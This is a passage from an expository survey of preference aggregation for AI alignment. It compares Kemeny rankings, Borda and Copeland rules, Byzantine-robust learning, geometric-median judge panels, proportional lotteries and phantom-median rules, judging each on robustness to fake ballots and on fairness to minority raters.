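An attacker can also exploit a single close pair in an otherwise settled ranking. Suppose 51 raters rank four restaurants a, b, c, d and 49 rank them b, a, c, d. Replacing two of the 51 ballots with the other ranking puts b first, although moving c above a would require replacing more than half of all ballots. Goibert and colleagues connect this to fake reviews, which can easily lift a product above its closest competitors.

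They fix this by allowing ties. A bucket ranking sorts items into ordered groups, called buckets, and treats the items within a bucket as equal. Four items have 24 strict rankings but 75 bucket rankings, and the numbers grow so fast with more items that searching for the best one is impractical. Their algorithm, Downward Merge, starts from Kemeny's ranking instead. It looks for runs of neighbouring buckets in which no pair of items has a split further from 50/50 than a threshold θ. It merges the run that comes closest to the threshold, then repeats until nothing more can merge.

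With θ at 0.05, this brings robustness close to the highest possible value on a profile concentrated on two neighbouring rankings. On randomly generated profiles from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to full rankings, robustness also rises a lot while the average distance to the ballots barely changes. With θ at 0.5, all the items merge into one bucket. No attacker can break this result, but it is useless because it ranks no item above another. These experiments all had four items, and the numerical method tends to overestimate how many ballots an attack needs.

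The main measure of robustness in these tests is also generous, because it counts breaking a tie as no movement. If a restaurant's owner pays for fake reviews and it goes from joint first to sole first, the manipulation has worked, but the measured displacement is zero. Goibert and colleagues offer a more symmetric distance that would count this change at half weight.

Merging can also leave close pairs exposed, because near-ties are not transitive. In one of their examples, 52 percent of raters prefer B to C, 51 percent prefer C to D, and 70 percent prefer B to D. At a threshold of 0.02, Downward Merge joins B and C first, because 52/48 is the larger of the two splits within the threshold. It can't then add D, because the 70/30 split between B and D exceeds the threshold. C therefore stays strictly above D on a 51/49 split, and an attacker with a little over 1 percent of the ballots can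 still change the result.

The effect of a tie on a minority depends on who breaks it. Suppose there are two answers, θ is 0.05 and a fair coin decides ties. Answer B is then never chosen below 45 percent support, chosen half the time from 45 to 55 percent, and always chosen above that. A group of 49 percent gains a great deal, but the twenty in the 80/20 example still get nothing. Raising θ to 0.3 would include them, but it would give them the same chance as the eighty, which is far more than their share. The tie also makes attacks less rewarding, because a few ballots can shift B's probability by at most one half, and moving it from 0 to 1 takes about a tenth of all ballots. If the developer breaks ties by hand, however, the near-majority gets only what the developer decides to give it.

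### Borda, Copeland and trimming

The Borda count and Copeland's rule are simpler to compute than Kemeny's ranking. The Borda count in effect orders items by their average position. Copeland's rule orders them by the number of head-to-head majorities they win minus the number they lose. Le Caillec and colleagues study both rules in a network with no central server, where agents repeatedly average their numbers with a neighbour's until every agent's numbers are close to the overall average.

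Both rules turn each ballot into a list of numbers, average the lists, and read a ranking off the average. For Borda the list contains positions, and for Copeland it contains a 1 or a 0 for each pair. Let r be the distance from the average to the nearest point where the ranking would change, and M the greatest length a ballot's list can have as a vector. Replacing a share ε of the ballots moves the average by at most 2Mε, so the ranking is safe as long as

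ε < r / (2M)

For the 80/20 vote, Borda's average positions are 1.2 and 1.8, so r is 0.6/√2, or about 0.42. With M equal to √5, the guarantee covers 9.5 percent of the ballots. For Copeland, r is 0.3 and M is 1, so the guarantee covers 15 percent. The true figure for both rules is 30 percent, so both guarantees are valid but lower than necessary. Neither rule has a single breakdown percentage for all profiles, because r approaches zero as two items approach a tie.

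Le Caillec and colleagues simulate 3,000 agents ranking seven alternatives to test the rules beyond the guarantee. Honest agents' rankings follow a Mallows model with φ = 0.6, and between 1 and 45 percent of the agents rank the alternatives in the reverse of the true order. Both rules withstand much more contamination than the bound guarantees. Early in the process, Copeland breaks at lower contamination levels than Borda, but its errors are smaller later.

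A calculation for a very large electorate, counted centrally, helps explain the early difference. With φ = 0.6, an honest rater orders two neighbouring alternatives correctly with probability 1/1.6, or 62.5 percent. Attackers who make up a share ε of the pool can flip that majority once (1 − ε) × 0.625 falls below one half, which happens when ε passes 20 percent. Copeland's and Kemeny's rankings are therefore safe up to 20 percent, whatever ballots the attackers submit. Under Borda, honest ballots put the top two alternatives 0.53 of a place apart on average. A reversed ballot puts them one place apart in the other direction, so the attackers need about 35 percent of the pool to flip the order.

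Ranking the runner-up first and the leader last does more damage to Borda than the reversed ranking, which Le Caillec and colleagues describe as the worst case. It puts the two candidates six places apart on every attacking ballot, so about 8 percent of the pool is enough to make the runner-up win. Borda is more robust than Copeland against reversed ballots but much less robust against ballots that rank the leader last.

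Whether agents with a reversed ranking count as attackers depends on how the experimenter defines an attack. The same paper treats them as attackers in its contamination test but as ordinary participants in a separate test of how fast the agents converge. In the convergence test, 30 percent of the rankings come from a second population centred on the reverse of the first one's ranking.

Trimming is meant to remove bad ballots before the count. *Statistical Depth Functions for Ranking Distributions* (Goibert, Clémençon and colleagues, 2022) defines the depth of a ranking as the largest possible distance between two rankings minus its average distance to the ballots, so median rankings are the deepest and unusual ones are shallow. With the Kendall tau distance, depth depends only on the pairwise shares, so it is quick to compute. The paper proposes trimming by depth until the pairwise majorities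 are consistent, meaning that if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c. Under a stronger form of this consistency, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all return the same ranking, so a Borda count on the trimmed ballots would be a fast substitute for Kemeny's rule.

The shallowest ballots may belong to a minority rather than to attackers. If 80 raters rank five answers a, b, c, d, e and 20 rank them in reverse, the majority's ballots have depth 0.8 and the minority's 0.2, so trimming the shallowest fifth deletes the minority completely. Filters that downweight unusual labels run the same risk. Meanwhile, the attack that buries the leader may get through. A ballot that moves the leader from first to last and leaves the rest in the true order disagrees with the true order on 6 of 21 pairs. The average honest ballot in the simulated population disagrees on about 5.5, so the attacker's ballots look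 fairly ordinary by that measure.

### What honest disagreement costs

Research on distributed learning has quantified what happens when honest participants differ. Many participants train one model together without sharing their data. Each sends a server its gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the change implied by its own data, and the server combines the gradients. A hostile participant, called Byzantine in this literature, can send anything. The participants could also be raters, each with a loss that measures how badly a reward model fits their preferences.

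Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, limit honest disagreement with two parameters, G and B. At every setting of the model, the average squared distance between an honest participant's gradient and the honest average must be at most

G² + B² × (length of the honest average gradient)²

The average gradient is zero at the best compromise, so G limits the disagreement that remains there, and B limits how fast disagreement grows away from that point. Earlier theory assumed that B is zero, which gives the familiar breakdown point of one half, but that assumption does not hold even for ordinary least-squares regression.

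An example with nine participants shows why B matters. In this example, the model is a single number. Three participants strongly want it to be 0, three strongly want it to be 1,000, and three hardly care but lean slightly towards 0. The server knows that up to three of the nine may be hostile.

If the three who want 0 are hostile, the honest participants are the three who want 1,000 and the three who hardly care, and the best result for them is close to 1,000. If the three who want 1,000 are hostile instead, the best result is 0. The server receives the same gradients in both cases, so it must be off by about 500 or more in one of them. Replacing 1,000 with a larger number increases this error without limit.

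Only the limit on honest disagreement could exclude this example, and at B = 1 it doesn't. Of the six honest participants, three have some gradient g and three have a gradient near zero. The average is g/2, and each participant is g/2 away from it, so the average squared distance equals the squared length of the average. B = 1 allows exactly that. In general, with n participants of whom f are hostile, f of the honest ones care and n − 2f don't. The ratio of the two quantities is then (n − 2f)/f. The example is possible once B² reaches that ratio, which means once

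f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²)

Allouah and colleagues prove this breakdown point, which is one half at B = 0 and one third at B = 1. At one third, honest participants outnumber hostile ones by two to one, but half of the honest ones are nearly indifferent. With six honest participants, three attackers can therefore match the three who decide the honest result.

Below the breakdown point, disagreement still sets a floor under the error. For any algorithm, there are cases where the honest participants' average loss exceeds its minimum by at least

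(G² / 8μ) × f / (n − (2 + B²)f)

where μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The table gives the last factor.

| Hostile share | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| 33.3% | 1.00 | no limit |

At B = 1, tripling the hostile share from 10 to 30 percent raises the floor by a factor of 21. The floor disappears if G is zero, which happens when all honest participants are content with the same model. Any robustness guarantee therefore depends heavily on the assumption that honest raters mostly agree.

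The goal here is the model that works best on average for honest participants, including those in a minority. A designer who wanted only the majority's answer would not count a minority's loss as an error, so the minimum achievable error would be lower. Part of the error in the table comes from trying to serve everyone.

Allouah and colleagues also trained a classifier of handwritten digits with ten honest participants, each holding examples of only one digit, and between one and nine hostile participants, who reversed the sign of their gradients. They tried four robust aggregation rules, including the geometric median, each after a step that mixes every gradient with its nearest neighbours. All four rules failed once the hostile share exceeded a quarter, which happened with four or more attackers. A breakdown point of one quarter would correspond to B² = 2. The experiment is deliberately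 extreme, since real participants rarely have just one kind of data, but it shows that rules with a nominal tolerance of one half can fail at a much smaller hostile share.

More recent work has not removed these limits. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, treat the case B = 0 and split the final error into two parts. One part shrinks as the participants compute more gradients. The other is proportional to the disagreement between honest participants and to the square root of the hostile share, and more computation does not reduce it. Their algorithms match their lower bounds on computation up to logarithmic factors, so any further reduction in computation would be small.

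*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) still treats 1/(2 + B²) as the ceiling, for the reason the nine participants illustrate. It also lists how close existing rules are known to come. At B = 1, where the ceiling is 33 percent, a rule based on Huber's estimator, which limits the pull of distant gradients, is guaranteed to converge only if fewer than 20 percent of participants are hostile. For the plain geometric median, the listed constant is too large to give any guarantee at B = 1, however few attackers there are. These are limits on what anyone has proved, and the rules may do better in practice.

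### Questions that have one answer

One objection to protecting the majority's answer is that it ignores minorities. If eighty raters outvote the same twenty on every question, the twenty never get the answer they prefer.

Defenders of the majority can argue that some questions have one answer. Whether a sum is correct or a cited court case exists does not depend on who is rating. If a fifth of raters believe that a dangerous dose of a drug is safe, they have no claim to see that dose recommended in a fifth of a chatbot's answers. The argument is convincing for such questions, but it justifies seeking the right answer, which the majority may not have. If twenty of a hundred raters are nurses, they could easily be the ones who know the dose. The argument also does not apply to questions of taste or offence, and a single comparison of two chatbot answers often mixes those with accuracy.

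The assumption that there is one right answer is more plausible for panels of AI judges. Developers often ask several language models to score a response on a few attributes, such as helpfulness, and then average the scores. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' score vectors. If two of three judges give identical scores, the geometric median equals those scores, whatever the third judge's scores are.

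Ignoring the third judge is often right, because judges can fail in mechanical ways. For example, when software can't read a judge's output, it may record zeros for every attribute. Acharya and colleagues found such failures in 0.59 percent of scores on one benchmark and 3.38 percent on another, where the smallest judge's rate was 33 percent. Zeros caused by a formatting error don't represent anyone's opinion, so no minority loses anything when the panel discards them.

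The paper's model assumes one true score for each answer, competent judges whose errors average to zero, and corruption of fewer than half the judges. In a test on attributes scored from 0 to 4, 30 percent of scores were replaced with random extremes. A panel of three small models then had a typical error of 1.18 using the geometric median and about 1.45 using the mean. A single model with about 18 times as many parameters as the whole panel had an error of 1.55 under the same corruption. Without corruption, the geometric median raised the error by at most 6.4 percent.

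The most dramatic result is less informative because corrupted scores could be arbitrarily far off the scale. The mean's error reached about 4,951 and the geometric median's about 9.2. Even 9.2 is worse than any valid set of scores could produce, and rejecting scores outside the range would have protected both methods.

On a panel of three, two corrupted judges can outvote the third. If each judge fails independently 30 percent of the time, at least two fail on 21.6 percent of answers. But Acharya and colleagues measured correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between real judges' scores. By their formula, even an unlimited number of judges with a correlation of 0.49 would reduce random error only about as much as two independent judges. If most of the judges share a preference for long answers, the geometric median will keep that bias and discount the judge without it.

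The judges may also disagree because the question has no single correct answer. In one of the three benchmarks, GPT-4 produced the reference scores, so the "true" score was another model's judgment. A judge that differed from it might have been broken, or might have scored the answer by different criteria.

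## The view that every group should be held to its share of a lottery

If the twenty raters who prefer B simply want something different from the other eighty, there is no mistake for a majority to correct. The proportional lottery gives them their answer a fifth of the time. It does the same for an operator who runs 20 percent of the accounts. Supporters count that as robustness, because no group, honest or hostile, gets more than its share.

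Under such a rule, a fake account has as much influence as a real one, however the votes are split. Under majority rule, a few fake accounts can decide a near-tie but can't change a lopsided result.

### A floor and a ceiling for each group

Kim and colleagues turn this view into two requirements. They group raters by favourite, so w_k is the share of raters who rank answer k first, and π(k) is the probability that the rule gives k. Population-proportional alignment is the floor from the opening section:

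π(k) ≥ α × w_k for every answer k, where 0 < α ≤ 1

The smallest ratio π(k)/w_k across all answers measures how proportional a lottery is, and a value of 1 means every answer gets exactly its share.

Population-bounded manipulability sets a ceiling. Suppose all the raters whose true favourite is k coordinate and submit whatever ballots they like, while everyone else's ballots stay the same. Whatever the group submits, the rule must satisfy

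π(k) ≤ γ₁ × w_k + γ₂, where γ₁ > 0 and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1

At γ₁ = 1, a group can raise its favourite's probability no higher than the group's own share of the raters. At γ₁ = 0.5, a group of 20 percent could raise it to as much as 0.6. For any γ₁ above zero, only a group that includes every rater can make its favourite certain to be chosen.

The proportional lottery meets both requirements in their strictest form, with α = 1 and γ₁ = 1. A group cannot give its favourite more first places than it has members, so lying gains it nothing. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for AI systems that make many decisions. If each rater's utility is a weighted sum of an outcome's features, then drawing one rater at random and deploying that rater's ideal model is strategyproof, meaning that no rater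 can do better by misreporting.

The developer can avoid giving everyone a chatbot built to one randomly drawn rater's taste, which sounds like a bad way to be fair. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the effects a model can have on raters' welfare form a convex set, so any average of achievable effects is also achievable. A single model that randomizes separately on each question can therefore give every rater the same expected welfare as the lottery, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

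### Why reward models and Nash learning fail both requirements

Standard reward-model training picks the Borda winner, so if 51 raters prefer A and 49 prefer B, it returns A every time. B's ratio is zero, which violates the floor for any α above zero.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) treats aggregation as a game. Two players each choose a lottery over the answers, and a player wins if a randomly drawn rater prefers the answer drawn from that player's lottery. The algorithm returns an equilibrium strategy, which no other lottery beats more than half the time. Social choice theorists call this a maximal lottery. It gives a Condorcet winner a probability of 1, so at 51/49 it also returns A every time.

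Both methods also let a group get far more than its share by lying about answers other than its favourite. Kim and colleagues give an example for Borda in which 30 raters rank the answers A > B > C, 45 rank them B > A > C, and 25 rank them C > A > B. Answer A wins with 130 points to B's 120 and C's 50. If the 45 move A to last place, A drops to 85 points and C rises to 95, so B wins with the support of 45 percent of the raters.

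Their example for maximal lotteries is more extreme. In a version with 600 raters, 206 favour A, 194 favour B and 200 favour C, and each group is evenly divided over the other two answers. A beats B by 306 to 294 and C by 303 to 297, so A gets a probability of 1. Then C's supporters all claim to prefer B to A. B now beats A by 394 to 206, a margin of 188, while A still beats C and C still beats B, each by 6. In a three-way cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so C gets 188/200, or 0.94, although a third of the raters favour it.

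### What pooled comparisons leave out

Computing the proportional lottery requires knowing each rater's favourite, which pooled pairwise comparisons don't reveal. As an earlier example showed, two populations can both split evenly on every pair even though one answer is the favourite of half the raters in the first population and of nobody in the second. An algorithm that uses only the pooled comparisons therefore can't return the proportional lottery for both.

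Kim and colleagues work out how much this costs. Suppose there are M answers and every pair splits evenly. Any lottery must give at least one answer a probability of 1/M or less. The comparisons are consistent with half the raters ranking that answer first and the other half ranking it last, in which case its share is 1/2 and its ratio is at most

(1/M) / (1/2) = 2/M

So no algorithm can guarantee a ratio above 2/M at every profile. With ten answers the limit is 0.2, and with a hundred it is 0.02. A chatbot could answer most questions in millions of ways, so applying the bound to each possible answer would guarantee almost nothing. The guarantee becomes useful if the developer first sorts the answers into a few types, or if the comparisons are more informative than an even split on every pair.

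### Sharing probability by worst pairwise support

The algorithm that Kim and colleagues propose starts from an upper limit on each answer's share. For each answer i, it finds the rival against which i does worst and records the share of raters who still prefer i:

u_i = the smallest share of raters who prefer i to j, over all rivals j

Everyone who ranks i first prefers it to that rival too, so w_i can't exceed u_i. The algorithm then gives each answer a probability proportional to its limit:

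π(i) = u_i / (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_M)

Since u_i is at least w_i, every answer's ratio π(i)/w_i is at least 1 divided by the sum of the limits. A developer can calculate that sum from the comparisons, so they know how proportional the lottery is guaranteed to be without knowing anyone's favourite.

The rule also achieves the best possible guarantee across all profiles. For any two answers i and j, u_i is at most the share who prefer i to j, and u_j is at most the share who prefer j to i, so the two limits add to at most 1. Averaging this bound over all pairs shows that the sum of all the limits is at most M/2, so the ratio is at least 2/M.

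Take a population in which 45 percent of raters rank the answers A, B, C, another 35 percent rank them B, C, A, and 20 percent rank them C, B, A. A has 45 percent support against both rivals. B has 55 percent against A and 80 percent against C. C has 55 percent against A but only 20 percent against B. The limits are therefore 0.45, 0.55 and 0.20, which add up to 1.20, and the lottery is about

A 0.375, B 0.458, C 0.167

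B beats both rivals head to head and has the highest Borda score, so standard reward-model training and Nash learning would both return B every time. That would leave 65 percent of raters with no chance of getting their favourite.

The lottery still isn't exactly proportional. The true shares are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, so B gets more than its share, while A and C each get 83 percent of theirs. No algorithm could guarantee every answer a larger fraction of its share from these comparisons alone. A second population, in which 25 percent rank the answers A, B, C, 20 percent A, C, B and 55 percent B, C, A, produces the same pairwise shares, but there 55 percent rank B first and nobody ranks C first. A lottery that gives every answer at least a fraction α of its share in both populations must give A, B and C probabilities of at least 0.45α, 0.55α and 0.20α. These sum to 1.2α, which cannot exceed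 1, so α is at most 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

### How much a bloc can gain

Kim and colleagues prove that raters whose favourite is k can never raise its probability above

u_k / (u_k + 1 − w_k)

where u_k comes from their honest ballots. The group does best by continuing to rank k first, which leaves u_k where it was. It can try to lower its rivals' limits by rearranging the rest of its ballots, but no rival's limit can fall below the share of raters who rank that rival first. Those shares add up to 1 − w_k.

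This bound is at most (1 + w_k)/2, a bound that holds at every profile and corresponds to γ₁ = 0.5 in the definition of population-bounded manipulability. The table shows both bounds for the example and the most each group can actually achieve by changing its ballots.

| Favourite | Share of raters | Honest probability | Highest achievable | Bound for this profile | General bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
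| A | 45% | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 0.725 |
| B | 35% | 0.458 | 0.458 | 0.458 | 0.675 |
| C | 20% | 0.167 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.600 |

C's supporters can raise C's probability to 0.20 by swapping their second and third choices and submitting C, A, B. That lowers B's limit from 0.55 to 0.35, so the limits add up to 1 and the lottery becomes exactly proportional. But it also moves probability from B, their true second choice, to A, their last. They benefit only if they value B less than about 31 percent as much as C, counting A as zero.

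The general bound is weak for small groups, since it allows a group of 1 percent to reach 0.505. The bound for the specific profile is much more informative because it depends on how many other raters like the answer. If everyone outside the group prefers one particular rival to k, then u_k equals w_k and the bound is w_k. An operator with 20 percent of the accounts who promotes such an answer gets at most 0.20. If half the other raters prefer the operator's answer to its strongest rival, u_k is 0.6 and the bound rises to 0.43.

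A small group's answer can get a probability close to one half only if nearly everyone else likes it. Suppose one of 100 raters ranks K first, and the other 99 each have a different favourite and rank K second. K's limit is 0.99 and each of the other 99 answers has a limit of 0.01, so K gets a probability of 0.5 without any manipulation. That is hard to call an abuse, because 99 percent of raters prefer K to any given alternative.

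The same example shows a weakness that the definition doesn't capture, because the ceiling limits only how much a group can help its favourite. Suppose one of the 99 moves K from second place to last, and assume that raters are otherwise about evenly divided over the remaining answers. K's limit barely changes, but the limits of 98 rivals double from 0.01 to 0.02, so K's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.33. Under the proportional lottery, changing one ballot in 100 can never move more than 0.01 of the probability. Any other rule that respects unanimity must be more sensitive than the lottery at some ε, but the increase here is large.

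Someone who can add answers as well as ballots can do more harm. Suppose 80 raters prefer A and 20 prefer B, and an operator replaces B with ten near-identical versions of it. The 80 prefer A to every version, the 20 prefer every version to A, and all the raters split evenly between any two versions. Each version has a limit of 0.2, while A's is 0.8, so the ten versions together get 2.0/2.8, or 71 percent of the probability. Under the proportional lottery, they would share the 20 raters' first choices and get 20 percent in total. Candidate answers sampled from a language model are often near-duplicates, so this could easily happen without an operator adding them. A developer who uses the rule needs to merge duplicates first.

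### Condorcet winners and the β parameter

No rule can satisfy population-proportional alignment and also always return a Condorcet winner. Suppose there are only two answers, and 80% of people prefer A while 20% prefer B. Returning the Condorcet winner means choosing A with probability 1, but population-proportional alignment with any positive α requires giving B some probability.

Kim and colleagues let the developer choose a point between the two. They multiply each limit by an exponential term before sharing out the probability:

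π(i) is proportional to u_i × exp(β × u_i)

At β = 0 this is the original rule. As β grows, probability concentrates on the answer with the highest limit. A Condorcet winner always has the highest limit, because it has more than 50 percent support against every rival, and so every rival has less than 50 percent against it.

In the three-answer example, B's probability rises from 0.46 at β = 0 to 0.64 at β = 5, 0.76 at β = 10 and 0.90 at β = 20. C's probability falls much faster than A's, from 0.167 to 0.041, then 0.008, then 0.0003, while A still has 0.10 at β = 20. The exponential penalizes low limits most heavily, so a moderate β leaves some probability for a large minority's answer and almost none for a small minority's. A developer who wants to favour the Condorcet winner without that effect could instead mix the two lotteries, for example by using the original rule half the time and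 returning the Condorcet winner otherwise. Every answer would then keep at least half of its original probability.

### Tests on film rankings and language models

For their first experiment, Kim and colleagues took 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings. They drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons from these rankings, trained each method on them, and repeated this 50 times. A method's win rate is the probability that a random rater prefers its film to one chosen uniformly at random.

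Standard reward-model training had a win rate of 0.778 and Nash learning 0.771, but both had a proportionality level of zero. At β = 0, the new rule had a win rate of 0.599 and a proportionality level of 0.487. Raising β eventually brought the win rate up to 0.778 and the proportionality level down to zero. The limits averaged 0.189 per film, or 3.78 in total, so the comparisons alone guarantee a level of about 0.26. This is well above the worst case of 0.1 for 20 films, and the new rule's level at β = 0 was nearly twice the guaranteed level.

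The win rate is a somewhat unfair test of a proportional rule, because it favors methods that return widely liked films and doesn't measure how well a method serves different tastes. It does show that a proportional rule makes the average rater less likely to get a film they prefer to a random one.

Under the new rule, groups gained much less from misreporting their preferences. When a single group did so, the probability of its favourite rose by an average of 0.061 under standard reward-model training, 0.012 under Nash learning, and 0.0009 under the new rule at β = 1. The new rule remained harder to manipulate than the other two methods for β up to 10.

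The second set of experiments fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model. The baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one dataset, 1,000 simulated raters gave their favourite of ten colours. The other two used 52,000 instructions and simulated populations whose preferences split 80/20, in one case between answers for a primary school pupil and answers for a PhD student, and in the other between friendly and unfriendly answers. GPT-4.1 wrote these answers and later classified what the trained models produced. In the table, the first number is the win rate against the original model and the second is the proportionality level.

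| Dataset | New rule, β = 0 | New rule, β = 1 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.616 / 0.088 | 0.843 / 0.000 | 0.857 / 0.000 |
| Expertise | 0.761 / 0.143 | 0.764 / 0.127 | 0.770 / 0.132 |
| Style | 0.840 / 0.501 | 0.853 / 0.364 | 0.848 / 0.379 |

The colours show the expected trade-off, but the trained models are much less proportional than the rule itself. With ten answers, the exact rule guarantees a level of at least 0.2 at every profile, but the model reached only 0.088. With two types of answer, the exact rule is perfectly proportional, so the level should be 1, but the models reached only 0.143 and 0.501. If the PhD students were the underrepresented group, they got the kind of answer they preferred about 3 percent of the time instead of 20 percent. On expertise, the new rule was barely more proportional than DPO.

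Kim and colleagues attribute the weak trade-off in the last two datasets to noise in GPT-4.1's classifications. The training also penalized the model for moving away from its original behaviour, which probably kept it from reaching the target shares. They describe the results as initial evidence that the method scales, which seems fair. The work appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. Its guarantees apply to the rule, and nobody has yet shown that they still hold when a language model is trained.

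### Harmful answers and second choices

The most serious practical objection is that a lottery can select harmful answers, such as the dangerous drug dose in the earlier example. Even if only 1 percent of accounts rank that dose first, a proportional lottery selects it in about 10,000 of every million conversations.

The rule of Kim and colleagues gives no probability to an answer that every rater ranks below the same alternative, because the answer's limit is then zero. But a single rater who disagrees makes the limit positive, and attackers will always disagree. A higher β would make the probability much smaller, but not zero.

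A developer can instead remove unsafe answers before running the lottery. For a lethal dose this is plainly right, and hardly any supporter of proportionality would object. But the filter would then provide the protection, and someone has to decide what it removes. If the eighty consider the twenty's preferred answer offensive, a broad enough definition of harm would bring back majority rule.

Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a more precise tool, a way to find the model that gives raters the highest total welfare while limiting how much any person or group may lose. It would suit cases where a lottery over favourites does badly because it ignores how much people care. Suppose eighty raters each gain one unit of welfare if A is chosen over B, and the other twenty each lose ten. B is better in total, by 200 units to 80, yet the lottery picks A 80 percent of the time, which a cap on harm could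 prevent.

A cap on harm requires knowing how strongly each rater feels, which raters can exaggerate. The proportional lottery resists manipulation partly because it does not use strength of feeling, so raters gain nothing by exaggerating it. With a cap on harm, a rater could claim to be badly hurt by every answer except their favourite, and an operator with many accounts could make the same claim from each one.

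Even when everyone cares equally, the lottery gives fewer raters their preferred answer on average than majority rule does. With an 80/20 split, majority rule satisfies 80 percent of raters, while the lottery satisfies an average of 68 percent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Supporters can reply that the minority goes from never getting its answer to getting it a fifth of the time, and that an average doesn't capture the value of this.

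The other main objection is that the proportional lottery counts only first choices. If 50 raters rank three answers A, C, B and the other 50 rank them B, C, A, the lottery never returns C, although everyone finds it acceptable and half the raters will dislike either alternative. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave lower choices to future work. Their own rule handles the case better than its definition of proportionality requires. Because every pair splits evenly, the comparisons don't rule out any of the three answers being the favourite of up to half the raters, so the rule gives each a probability of one third. C would get no probability if the developer asked raters for their favourites and used the proportional lottery.

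### Robust lotteries protect the worst-off group

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries*, also propose a lottery that they call robust, but in a different sense. They want to choose among AI models for a varied population of users, and they are concerned that a choice made for the average user may serve some group badly, rather than with attackers.

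They first show that the maximal lottery can change abruptly when the mix of users changes. In their example, English-speaking users prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each time by 80 percent to 20. Spanish-speaking users have the same preferences except that 80 percent prefer model 3 to model 1, which creates a cycle. If English speakers are 51 percent of the population, model 1 beats both others and gets a probability of 1. If they are 49 percent, models 1 and 3 get about 0.495 each.

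A robust lottery is the one with the best worst-case result. For each candidate lottery p, Khalaf and colleagues consider every population mix w within total variation distance ρ of the observed mix, and every opposing model j. They choose the p that maximizes

the minimum, over w and j, of the share of users who prefer p's model to j

This is the maximal lottery when ρ = 0, while at ρ = 1 the lottery must do as well as it can in every group separately. In the example, always choosing model 1 gives a win rate of only 20 percent among Spanish speakers against model 3. At ρ = 1 the robust lottery chooses model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third of the time, and its win rate is at least 40 percent in each group against every model.

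The robust lottery doesn't hold groups to their share. Suppose the two known groups are the eighty who prefer A and the twenty who prefer B. For any ρ below 0.3, A has a majority in every population mix considered, so the lottery always returns A. Above 0.3, B's probability rises, reaching one half at ρ = 0.8 and staying there. The twenty therefore get less than their share when ρ is low and more when it is high, and at ρ = 1 even a group of two raters would get one half. If the known groups were instead language groups, each split 80/20 for A, the lottery would return A at every value of ρ.

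Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 37,109 votes cast between April and July 2025 on LMArena, a website where users compare the answers of two AI models. They grouped the votes by the language of the prompt. The maximal lottery put all its probability on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With ρ = 1, the robust lottery spread its probability over several models and had a higher win rate in the worst-served group, but a modestly lower one in the best-served groups. It was also more stable, as the gap between win rates on the votes used to choose the lottery and on held-out votes fell from about 6 percentage points to about 2. Khalaf and colleagues found similar improvements on a second dataset, HUMAINE, where they grouped raters by ethnicity.

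A high ρ protects small groups, and for the same reason it makes them attractive to attackers. Only 2,565 of the LMArena votes (about 7 percent) came from Chinese prompts, but at ρ = 1 they constrain the lottery as much as the 26,172 votes from English prompts. For one pair of models, the Chinese preference was based on five votes. Khalaf and colleagues smooth such small counts, which reduces the effect, but an operator who wanted to influence the lottery would still do better to write prompts in Chinese than in English.

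Small groups can also fare badly under this kind of protection when there is no attacker. MaxMin-RLHF, an earlier method, trains a separate reward model for each group and then trains the language model to satisfy whichever group is worst off. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested it on film reviews, with a majority that liked positive text and a minority that liked concise text. The minority's results came close to the majority's only when it made up at least about 20 percent of the population. Below that, there were too few comparisons to learn its preferences. Mukherjee and colleagues improve the estimates by using the full dataset to learn features that all groups share, which raises win rates by up to 20 percent over MaxMin-RLHF. Their analysis and the robust lottery both assume that the developer knows each rater's group, whereas the rule of Kim and colleagues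 needs only the pooled comparisons.

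## The view that each rater's pull on a score should be capped

Sometimes a developer needs a number instead of a choice between answers, such as how cautious a chatbot should be about medical questions, from 0 (answer everything) to 1 (always send people to a doctor). If eighty raters want 0 and twenty want 1, a result between the two can give the twenty some influence on every conversation without a lottery.

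The mean of the ballots is 0.2, which is proportional. It is also as robust as the proportional lottery, because ballots lie between 0 and 1 and replacing a share ε of them moves the mean by at most ε. But raters can gain by exaggerating when the score is the mean. If the twenty want 0.5, the mean of honest ballots is 0.1, and the twenty can raise it to 0.2 by claiming to want 1. Raters can't gain by exaggerating when the score is the median, but here the median is 0 whatever the twenty report.

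Supporters of a cap want a rule with the advantages of both. Every rater would have the same small pull on the result, and reporting a more extreme number would not increase it.

### The uniform phantom rule

In *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location*, Aziz, Lam and colleagues (2021) study a rule that caps each rater's pull when positions lie between 0 and 1. With n raters, the rule adds n − 1 fixed points, called phantoms, at 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n − 1)/n. It returns the median of the phantoms and the raters' positions.

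For ten raters, the phantoms are at 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9. If eight raters are at 0 and two are at 1, the 19 points in order are eight zeros, the nine phantoms and two ones. The median is the tenth point, 0.2. Without the phantoms, the median would be 0.

If the two raters move from 1 to 0.5, the first ten points are still eight zeros, 0.1 and 0.2, so the result, which is the tenth point, stays at 0.2. Raters who want 0.5 therefore gain nothing by claiming to want 1. If the two raters want 0.15, the tenth point is 0.15 and they get the score they want.

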